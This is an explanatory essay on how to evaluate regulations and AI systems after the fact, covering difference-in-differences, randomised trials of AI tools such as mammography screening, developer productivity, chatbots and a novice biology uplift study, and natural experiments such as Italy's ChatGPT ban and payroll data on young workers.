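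An agency's decision can be right even when its forecast was badly wrong. Forecasts for the US airbag rule overstated how many lives airbags would save by a factor of three or more, according to the White House report, but a later analysis found that airbags were still a relatively good investment.

### A rule that never took effect

The same report happens to include a case that shows how a before-and-after comparison can credit a rule with a change it didn't cause. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule to reduce muscle and joint injuries at work, and forecast that ten years of compliance would reduce these injuries from about 647,000 to 517,000 a year. Congress repealed the rule four months later, before it had taken effect, but by 2003 the number had still fallen to 435,000.

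If the rule had survived, a before-and-after comparison would have made the whole fall in injuries look like its effect. The budget office even suggested that the rule would have been counterproductive, but that doesn't follow, because injuries might have fallen further with the rule in place.

### Pulp mills inside and outside the rule

In 1998 EPA issued its "Cluster Rule" on toxic releases from pulp and paper mills. Of about 490 mills, 155 had to meet strict limits on toxic air pollution, and 96 of those had to meet strict water limits too. Gray and Shadbegian (2015), in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*, based a difference-in-differences estimate on this variation in coverage. They followed about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009 and included only mills that make pulp, because pulping causes most of the pollution.

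These are their results for mills under both sets of limits. The ranges come from using two statistical models.

| Pollutant | EPA's forecast reduction | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 99% | 99% to air, 96% to water |
| Toxic air pollutants | 59% | 17–30% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 49% | 36–58% |
| Particulates | 37% | No significant change |

The chloroform forecast may be less accurate than it looks, because much of the fall in chloroform came in the 1990s, before the limits took effect in about 2001. The estimate compares average releases before and after that date, so the estimated effect of the rule can include a decline that was already under way at the covered mills.

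Whether the rule deserves credit for the mills' early changes depends on why they made them. EPA had proposed a tougher version of the rule in 1993, and some firms later asked for rewards because they had already installed the equipment. If they were anticipating the rule, it deserves some credit. But states were also setting limits on dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine, and most mills in one survey faced such limits by 1991. By EPA's own figures, the industry's dioxin discharges fell from 70 grams a year in 1992 to 15 in 1995, and the agency expected the rule to remove only another 11. Gray and Shadbegian suggest that the rule's direct effect may have been mostly to reduce pollution from the mills that had lagged behind.

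A second study of the same rule found much less benefit for water. In *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Rules Setting Best Available Technology Limits*, Fraas and Egorenkov (2015) found that after EPA published the final rule, the covered mills cut toxic discharges little or no more than other mills did. The study covered a broader set of chemicals than the first, but its later starting point probably explains part of the difference in results.

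The comparison would also fail if pollution at covered and uncovered mills had been changing differently for other reasons. Covered mills were larger, and those under the water limits released far more chloroform, so they had more to cut. Gray and Shadbegian repeated the analysis with pairs of similar mills and got similar results. Pairing helps with differences they could observe, such as output and age, but not with those they couldn't.

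*Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule* found that the EPA had overestimated capital costs by 30% to 100%, probably in part because some mills closed or merged. A mill that closes does not buy pollution-control equipment, but its closure may impose other costs that the comparison leaves out.

### Eggs and the other Salmonella strains

A nationwide rule leaves no uncovered farms to compare with, so researchers sometimes have to compare outcomes instead. In 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required egg farmers to control *Salmonella* Enteritidis, a strain that spreads mainly through eggs. The FDA forecast that the rule would reduce illnesses by 79,000 a year (range 30,000 to 191,000), or 37%.

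*How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?* (Lutter, 2015) used illnesses from other *Salmonella* strains as the comparison. These strains are common in poultry but not in eggs, and the same risk factors affect them. If a hot summer made all kinds of *Salmonella* more common, the comparison would remove that effect.

Lutter could not detect any effect of the rule. A small effect could have been lost in the ordinary variation between years, but the data ruled out FDA's best estimate of 79,000. This makes the result more informative than one from a study that had too little data to find anything.

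The comparison fails if something other than the rule changes the number of illnesses from the other strains. If better hygiene at poultry processors cut those illnesses by 20% in the same years, an egg rule that cut illnesses from its target strain by 20% would appear to have had no effect. The rule could also interfere with the comparison if cleaner egg farms spread less of the other strains, though FDA's evidence suggests that the controls mostly affect the target strain.

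Farmers may also have acted before the final rule. Minor and Parrett (2016), in *A retrospective review of the economic impact…*, studied the rule as FDA first proposed it. Using data from 1998 to 2008, they estimated that the proposal alone prevented between 308 and 434 illnesses a year. If so, Lutter's "before" period already includes some of the benefit. Their estimate is far below FDA's forecast of 79,000, but the two may not be on the same scale, because the forecast includes illnesses that no laboratory confirmed, which officials estimate by multiplying the confirmed cases.

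The multiplier affects the evaluation as well as the forecast. Lutter notes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a lower multiplier, which would reduce the benefits further. With that multiplier and a lower estimate of how often *Salmonella* causes severe complications, the benefits may have been smaller than the forecast costs.

### Sewage plants that asked for loans

The Clean Water State Revolving Fund lends federal money to public sewage treatment plants through the states. In one of the studies that Morgenstern summarises, Harrington and Malinovskaya compared plants that received loans between 2007 and 2014 with plants in the same state that had applied for loans but were turned down. The study covered hundreds of plants in Iowa, Indiana, Maryland and Texas.

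Refused applicants are a better comparison for the funded plants than plants that never applied, because all applicants wanted to do the work. In all four states, the funded plants significantly improved the water they discharged. They also tended to discharge cleaner water than the others before the loans, which raises doubts about whether the money went where it could do the most good.

The reliability of this comparison depends on why states refused some applicants and what the refused plants did next. If states preferred well-run plants that would have improved anyway, the estimate overstates the loans' effect. Some refused plants may have postponed repairs in the hope of getting a cheap loan later, which would also inflate the estimate. Others may have borrowed elsewhere and made the same improvements, in which case the comparison would measure only the difference between two sources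 of money.

### The price of a biofuel credit

EPA's Renewable Fuel Standard requires the fuel industry to use set amounts of biofuel, and companies can trade credits to meet their share. A company will buy a credit only if that is cheaper than using more biofuel itself. The credit price is therefore a rough estimate of the extra cost of the last gallon the rule requires, and it can be used without a comparison group.

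Lade, Lin and Smith, whose study Morgenstern also summarises, found that biofuel credit prices exceeded EPA's cost forecast by as much as 1,400% in 2013 and again in 2014. EPA had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels and the equipment to distribute them, or for how unpredictable oil and biofuel prices are.

Credit prices are a poor measure of total cost if the last gallon of biofuel is much more expensive than the first. If the first gallon adds 5 cents to costs and the last adds 50, all credits will trade at about 50 cents, so multiplying that price by the number of gallons overstates the total cost. Lade, Lin and Smith therefore treated the price as an upper bound on cost.

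Traders may also push prices up by speculating on future rules, and prices fell when EPA announced that it would reduce the required amounts. But average and median prices were well above the forecast, so EPA almost certainly underestimated the cost, even if the 1,400% figure reflects a brief peak.

### When rules get credit for other changes

The appliance study in Morgenstern's summary had neither a comparison group nor a market price. Taylor, Spurlock and Yang compared the prices and performance of five types of appliance with what the Department of Energy had forecast. All five were cheaper than expected, and most performed at least as well as before. But with this method, every improvement beyond the forecast counts as an effect of the standards, including any that manufacturers would have made anyway. This weakness is serious because so much of the evidence that costs were overestimated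 comes from appliances.

The study may also have missed a problem that appeared in everyday use, because it judged quality largely from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that relies on laboratory tests. Front-loading washing machines grew mould, and owners of machines made between 2001 and 2010 later won compensation in a nationwide settlement.

Changes in other industries cause the same problem. According to Harrington and colleagues, forecasts for the 1990 acid rain rules did not include about two million tons of cuts in sulphur dioxide that came from railway deregulation and other unrelated causes. Anyone comparing emissions before and after the rules would have credited those cuts to EPA.

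A comparison group accounts for such changes if they affect both groups equally, but it creates another problem when firms in the two groups compete. Suppose a rule cuts pollution at covered mills from 100 tons to 60, while uncovered mills take some of their orders and go from 100 tons to 110. A difference-in-differences estimate gives a reduction of 50 tons per covered mill, but the actual reduction is 40, and part of that pollution moved to the uncovered mills. Researchers can instead compare against plants in other industries, as one of the studies that Morgenstern summarises did, but those plants may follow different trends.

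### Which rules researchers choose

Resources for the Future first planned to study whole classes of rules, such as every air toxics standard, so that nobody could pick only the interesting ones. Data problems made this impossible, so it held two competitions for proposals, one for its own staff and one for outsiders, and chose the winners partly for their originality and scientific merit. Researchers naturally propose rules for which they expect to find data and a publishable result.

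A study's conclusion can depend on which rules it examines. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examined five industries and found important reductions in emissions from printing and from pulp and paper, but little or no extra reduction from oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture.

The older surveys have similar gaps. Eight of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues studied used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules make up a tiny fraction of all regulation. Agencies had overestimated costs for seven of the eight, so including them probably exaggerates the general tendency to overestimate. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the sample has so many market rules because they produce better data and economists like them.

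*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) points out that 13 of the 18 EPA rules in the White House review were pesticide bans or restrictions, and that the evidence on these 13 came from a single unpublished study. The review scored most of the pesticide rules as accurate on benefits by definition, because the forecast benefit of a ban was that people would stop using the chemical. Pesticide rules accounted for 12 of the review's 18 accurate benefit forecasts.

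Morgenstern recommends drawing rules at random from all major regulations. This would remove the bias only if researchers could evaluate every rule drawn. When Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts, several recommended rules that they believed had been studied in detail, but the researchers could not find the evidence.

### Records kept for other reasons

The pulp-mill studies were possible because of the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which plants above a certain size report their toxic releases each year. It includes plants that a given rule doesn't cover, so the comparison group was already in the data. Lutter's egg study similarly relied on FoodNet, a government database of food-borne illness that records other *Salmonella* strains as well as the one FDA was targeting. Neither source exists to evaluate these rules.

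Studies are much harder to do where no such register exists. The study of sewage loans had to combine data from more than half a dozen federal and state sources. Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of what 13 EPA rules had cost and found that power plants were studied most, largely because government agencies collect detailed data on individual boilers. Even so, only a few of the studies provided information about a rule's total cost. Evaluators of AI will need similar records that cover non-users as well as users.

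Researchers who rely on a register are also limited to what it records. Concern about dioxin led to the Cluster Rule, but the Toxics Release Inventory did not include dioxin until 2000, when many mills had already reduced their releases. Gray and Shadbegian had to study chloroform instead.

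## Randomised trials of AI systems in use

Evaluators of past rules had to find their comparison groups, such as mills outside a rule or plants that had been refused a loan, and then argue that the groups were alike. Random assignment makes most of that argument unnecessary. If a coin toss decides who gets an AI system, nothing about a person can affect which group they join, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Apart from chance, the two groups would therefore have the same average outcome without the system:

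E[Y(0), people given the system] = E[Y(0), people not given it].

Chance differences between groups shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. Larger groups don't reduce the bias from a confounder, so comparing a million people who chose to use a chatbot with a million who didn't can give a very precise but wrong estimate of the chatbot's effect.

Researchers running a trial also have to decide what the comparison group gets instead of the AI system. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, nearly all of them randomised. Some had given the comparison group only basic internet search, while others had provided human experts or other software. A model that looks very useful compared with basic search can look useless compared with these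 stronger alternatives.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot cancers. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

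*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reported that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms were equally common in both groups.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). It was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

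The trial was designed to test whether AI would make interval cancers more than 20% more common, and it narrowly ruled that out. This is useful to a hospital that is short of radiologists, because AI also reduced the number of scans they had to read.

The detection rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. That is about 80 more with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up later. Some of the extra cancers might have taken more than two years to cause symptoms, and some might never have caused any. Telling these apart would take longer follow-up, ideally including data on deaths.

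These results apply to one version of the software and one way of dividing up the scans. A later version that sent more scans to a single radiologist might save more labour and miss more cancers. But a hospital can use a fixed version of a screening tool for years, so these results may stay relevant for longer than results about a chatbot.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial that randomised tasks rather than people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced software developers listed real work they planned to do on projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. If AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor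 Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could still use search engines on the tasks where AI was not allowed.

The effect was the percentage change in the average time per task:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1.

AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Forecasts from economists and machine-learning experts were further off.

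The slowdown finding is now out of date, because developers have moved on to much better models. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust surveys about time saved. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

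In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. It also concluded that the data were unreliable, because some developers had declined to take part and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

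A trial can miss most of an effect if participants hold back some of their tasks. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her work and makes no difference to the rest, saving her a quarter of her time overall. If she submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will correctly find no effect on those tasks but miss the saving.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of theirs. This is a more serious problem because it undoes the randomisation. If people give up on their hardest tasks only when they have no AI, the times recorded without it will be misleadingly short.

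Another difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a developer may now build a small tool every week that she would never have built by hand. METR (2026) argues that the gain in value should fall between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI and the larger speed-up on the tasks they do now.

One solution is to compare AI models with each other, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave everyone the same programming task and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result covers only one task, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

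### Chatbots and loneliness

A trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also lacked a group without AI, which matters more here because people want to know whether chatbots make their users lonelier. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. All nine groups used GPT-4o.

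Across the groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so these are before-and-after figures, like the six-day fall in waiting times at the benefit offices.

The trial also found that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But nobody assigned them to heavy use, so something else may explain the link. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but it can't adjust for everything that happened afterwards. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

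Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than it looks. After adjustment for daily use, people assigned to voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people assigned to text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. But voice itself increased daily use, from an average of 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, whereas six minutes was typical with the engaging voice. Adjusting for daily use compares these two people, so it can bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

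Trials can include a group that doesn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a 2025 trial, assigned people either to use Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI.

These results are a weak guide to what happens to someone who talks to a current model for hours a day over several years. The average participant used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day. Such a trial also partly tests the model's conversational manner, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models.

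### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers have also used trials to test whether AI could help people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters that normally screen such requests turned off.

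Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that AI was no help.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. Growing cells was the task where most people succeeded. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish them. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

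A trial's result also depends on which outcome it measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory, and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Answering questions about biology is a different skill from keeping cells alive. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

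### Results that go out of date

The AI changed even during those eight weeks. Participants got access to GPT-5 after OpenAI released it on 7 August, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The results came out in February 2026 but covered the models of the previous summer.

Developers do not always announce updates. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the researcher's team was designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches some people in the AI group before others, they receive different treatments. Using a fixed snapshot of the model would prevent this, but only the developer can guarantee access to one.

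Testing a fixed snapshot of a model doesn't make a trial's result apply to the next model. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a trial means recruiting new people. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of AI and programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. All 14 had appeared by 2025, so none tested the models that programmers use at the end of 2026.

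Some trial results go out of date faster than others. If newer models are at least as helpful as older ones, an old finding that AI helps people is still good evidence of a minimum benefit. An old finding that AI did not help people do something dangerous is much less reassuring, because a better model might help them, so the laboratory trial can't show that current models are safe.

The comparison group's results usually last longer, since they don't depend on the model. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed about how well novices would do without AI. A post by one of the trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), argues that this baseline will make future trials easier to interpret. But the baseline can also become outdated, because people who have spent years learning with AI may perform differently without it.

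Comparing each new model with the last one could also keep old results useful. Suppose people need ten hours for a task without AI and eight with model A, and a later trial finds that people using model B need three-quarters as long as those using model A. People using model B should then need six hours. This works only if both trials use similar people and tasks, and any errors accumulate with each comparison.

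GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials about every six months, separately from companies' release schedules. It identifies a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage operations, as a bigger obstacle than money.

### How many people a rare harm requires

Many of the harms people fear from AI are rare, and rare harms need very large trials. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people suffer some serious harm in a year, such as a psychiatric emergency, and that using a chatbot doubles this to 2 in 10,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

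n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the chatbot. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.00009999 + 0.00019996) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000.

The trial would need about 470,000 people in total. Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other, and chance can easily change either count by several cases. The table gives the results for other rates.

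| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |

Small effects are as hard to detect as rare ones. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 women in each group. If AI reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

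A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could easily find 470,000 people. Measuring the harm would be harder, because the company sees conversations and not hospital admissions. It also can't stop people in the comparison group from using a rival's chatbot. If half of that group does, and the rival's product is equally harmful, the group's rate of harm rises to 1.5 in 10,000. The trial then needs 2.2 million people (1.1 million in each group), nearly five times as many.

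### Slow and society-wide effects

Trials can settle questions about effects that are fairly common, appear within weeks or months, and fall on the people using the system. They can show whether a coding assistant saves time on a given task, or whether a screening tool finds more tumours. With enough participants and good medical records, they can also detect some fairly rare harms.

Slow effects are harder to measure in a randomised trial. The Swedish trial needed about two years of follow-up just to count interval cancers. A trial of whether radiologists who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to read scans without it might take ten years, and few would agree to go without AI for that long. A company can randomly delay some users' access to a new model, but it can compare them with users who have access only until the delay ends.

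Trials that randomise individuals can mislead when people compete with one another. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and researchers give a random half of them an AI system that improves their applications. If 60 of the people with the system and 40 of those without it get jobs, the system will appear to raise a person's chance of getting a job from 40% to 60%. But if all 200 applicants had the system, there would still be only 100 jobs, so their average chance of getting one would be 50%, the same as if nobody had it.

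Researchers can sometimes avoid this by randomising whole towns instead of individuals, so that most people who compete with each other are in the same group. This works for a training programme that a government can introduce one town at a time, but a new frontier model usually becomes available in thousands of towns on the same day. Researchers therefore rely mostly on comparisons without randomisation to study effects on a whole labour market.

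## Comparisons without randomisation

People gain or lose access to an AI system at different times. A government may block a chatbot, a server may fail, or some employers may buy a tool a year before others. Researchers call such events natural experiments, and use them to compare people whose access changed with people whose access did not. Nobody assigned access at random, so researchers have to argue that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event.

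### How researchers use an event

An outage comes closest to random assignment, because a server failure usually has nothing to do with how any one user's work is going (though overloaded servers do fail when people are busiest). But most outages last only hours. A programmer who loses her AI assistant may answer email until it is back and write the code then, so the drop in her output during the outage overstates what she loses without the assistant. An outage also can't show how well she would work if she had never had the assistant and had kept up her own skills.

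An event study extends difference-in-differences to many periods. Researchers pick a reference month just before the event. For every other month t, they calculate

βₜ = (Eₜ − E₀) − (Cₜ − C₀),

where E is the average outcome in the exposed group, C is the average in the comparison group, and 0 marks the reference month. If the estimates stay near zero before the event and then move, the event is a plausible cause. The method needs parallel trends, which also means that nothing else hit only one of the groups at about the same time. This is a problem for studies of American jobs that start with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because US interest rates had begun to rise that March.

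Synthetic control is useful when only one country or company is exposed, because it compares that one with a weighted mix of others. Suppose an index of software output stands at 100 in Italy, 110 in France and 85 in Portugal. A mix of 60% France and 40% Portugal also comes to 100. Italy then bans a chatbot, and the index moves to 99 in Italy, 112 in France and 88 in Portugal. The mix is now at 102.4, so the estimated effect of the ban is 99 − 102.4 = −3.4 points. Researchers choose weights that make the mix track Italy over many earlier months. They have to assume that the mix would have kept tracking Italy without the ban, and that the ban did not affect France or Portugal.

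An instrumental variable is something that changes how much people use a system but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose the instrument is a ban that cuts the share of developers who use a chatbot from 50% to 20%, and average output falls by 3%. If the whole fall comes from the 30% of developers who stopped, their output must have dropped by 3% / 0.3 = 10%. The estimate is wrong if the ban also lowers output by another route, such as by making developers spend a day looking for a way around it.

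Many studies of AI's effect on jobs have no event that affected only some workers, so they compare occupations by their exposure to AI. An occupation's exposure is the extent to which AI could do or speed up its tasks, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how several prominent studies combine exposure ratings with employment records to see whether more exposed occupations have fared worse. This comparison requires that more and less exposed occupations were following the same trend before AI arrived.

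### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian government banned ChatGPT over concerns about data privacy, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy for about four weeks. Developers in other European countries kept access. Several researchers used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to measure the ban's effect, because it records what each user does and when.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but their release rate quickly recovered. Their total activity on GitHub did not change systematically, and neither did the activity of developers without an organisation.

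The 50% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. A release packages code often written over several weeks, so a developer who publishes on Wednesday instead of Monday has lost little. Releases were also one of several outcomes the study examined, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will change by chance.

A later study of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, and only small falls in routine work such as debugging. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days of the ban, and this effect then shrank. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down, as experiments have found it can do on tasks beyond its abilities. But recorded activity is a rough measure of productivity, because it counts failed attempts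 as well as successful ones.

*Beyond Code* (2025) compares developers' weekly activity in Italy with activity in France and Portugal before, during and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. It estimates the effects of the ban and of its end separately, which helps rule out coincidence. If losing ChatGPT changed how people worked, getting it back should at least partly reverse the change. A strike or a holiday in Italy is unlikely to explain both the change and its reversal.

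Workarounds weaken all these comparisons. OpenAI blocked people by location, so a developer in Milan could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. For example, if half of Italian developers used ChatGPT and losing it would cut their output by 10%, a complete ban would reduce average output by 5%. If 60% of those users got around the ban, the reduction would be only 2%. Other AI tools also remained available. *Beyond Code* relies on the location users give on GitHub, which may be out of date.

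The quick recovery may therefore mean that developers didn't need ChatGPT much, or that they were using it again by Wednesday. Even the initial drop in releases could be partly due to time spent setting up a VPN. It's impossible to tell from GitHub's records which explanation is right, because they don't show who was using ChatGPT.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A gradual launch can reveal more than a short ban because people who gain access keep it. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They compared changes in students' answers at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet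 have it.

After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to about 27 students in every hundred. The effect was strongest among students whose characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it seemed to grow with time on the platform. Because Facebook reached whole campuses, the estimate also includes any effect that friends' use had on students. Trials that pay scattered individuals to leave a platform miss most of any such effect.

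The comparison is weaker because Facebook chose the order in which colleges got access, starting with elite universities and reaching many community colleges much later. Eckles (2023) points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that the study had to sort colleges into four groups by semester, because the survey's owner would not release exact dates for individual colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. The study also assumes that students at Harvard and at a community college would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, and that assumption may not hold.

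The result also depends on that comparison. Leaving out either the first group or the last makes the estimate statistically insignificant. Without the first group, it is 0.059, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. That range includes both zero and the original estimate, so the smaller sample neither refutes nor confirms the finding. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had Facebook for longest and that some of their analysis found larger effects among students at higher risk, so leaving that group out could make the average effect look too small. Eckles accepts this as a point about the size of the effect, but his main doubt is whether Facebook caused it.

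The choice of statistical method also matters. The traditional regression for staggered launches partly compares colleges that are just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. If Facebook's harm grows over time, mental health at the early colleges is still getting worse, so the comparison hides some of the harm at the later ones. The economist Scott Cunningham, whom Eckles quotes, noted that the traditional method showed no effect here while three newer methods did, and wrote that someone doing the study five years earlier would have found nothing.

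Despite these doubts, the study shows that researchers can evaluate a platform after its launch if they can find the launch dates and someone was already surveying the people it reached. But the study appeared in November 2022, about 16 years after Facebook opened to the public. The Facebook of 2004 had no feed of posts, and the study can't show the effects of features that came later. If an AI company released a product region by region and published the dates, researchers could start within months. Choosing the order by lottery would also avoid the Harvard problem.

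### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, a US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at firms that ADP served throughout the period. They sort occupations into five groups by their exposure to language models.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is

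1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%.

In the data to July 2025, the same measure was 15%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of those they already employed.

Comparing only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations gives a difference of 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 25. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, with an interval from a 20-point fall to a 1-point rise. Which figure is better depends on why education matters. If employers hired fewer graduates because the pandemic damaged their training, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. If AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect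 the study is meant to measure.

The occupations were not on parallel paths before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal, but that leaves about 17 to explain. Rising interest rates don't seem to be the cause, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes the estimate. Excluding technology firms doesn't change it much either.

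The strongest sign that AI is involved in the fall in young people's employment comes from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Their employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but did not fall in the same way in occupations where users mostly get its help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

The gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 is 13 points in ADP's records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Young people may also have moved to firms outside ADP's sample, which contains few very small businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues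 therefore warn against applying the 19% to the whole economy, and describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

### Danish workers who adopted chatbots

ADP's records identify workers' occupations but not whether their employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected that information in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of everyone's monthly pay and hours.

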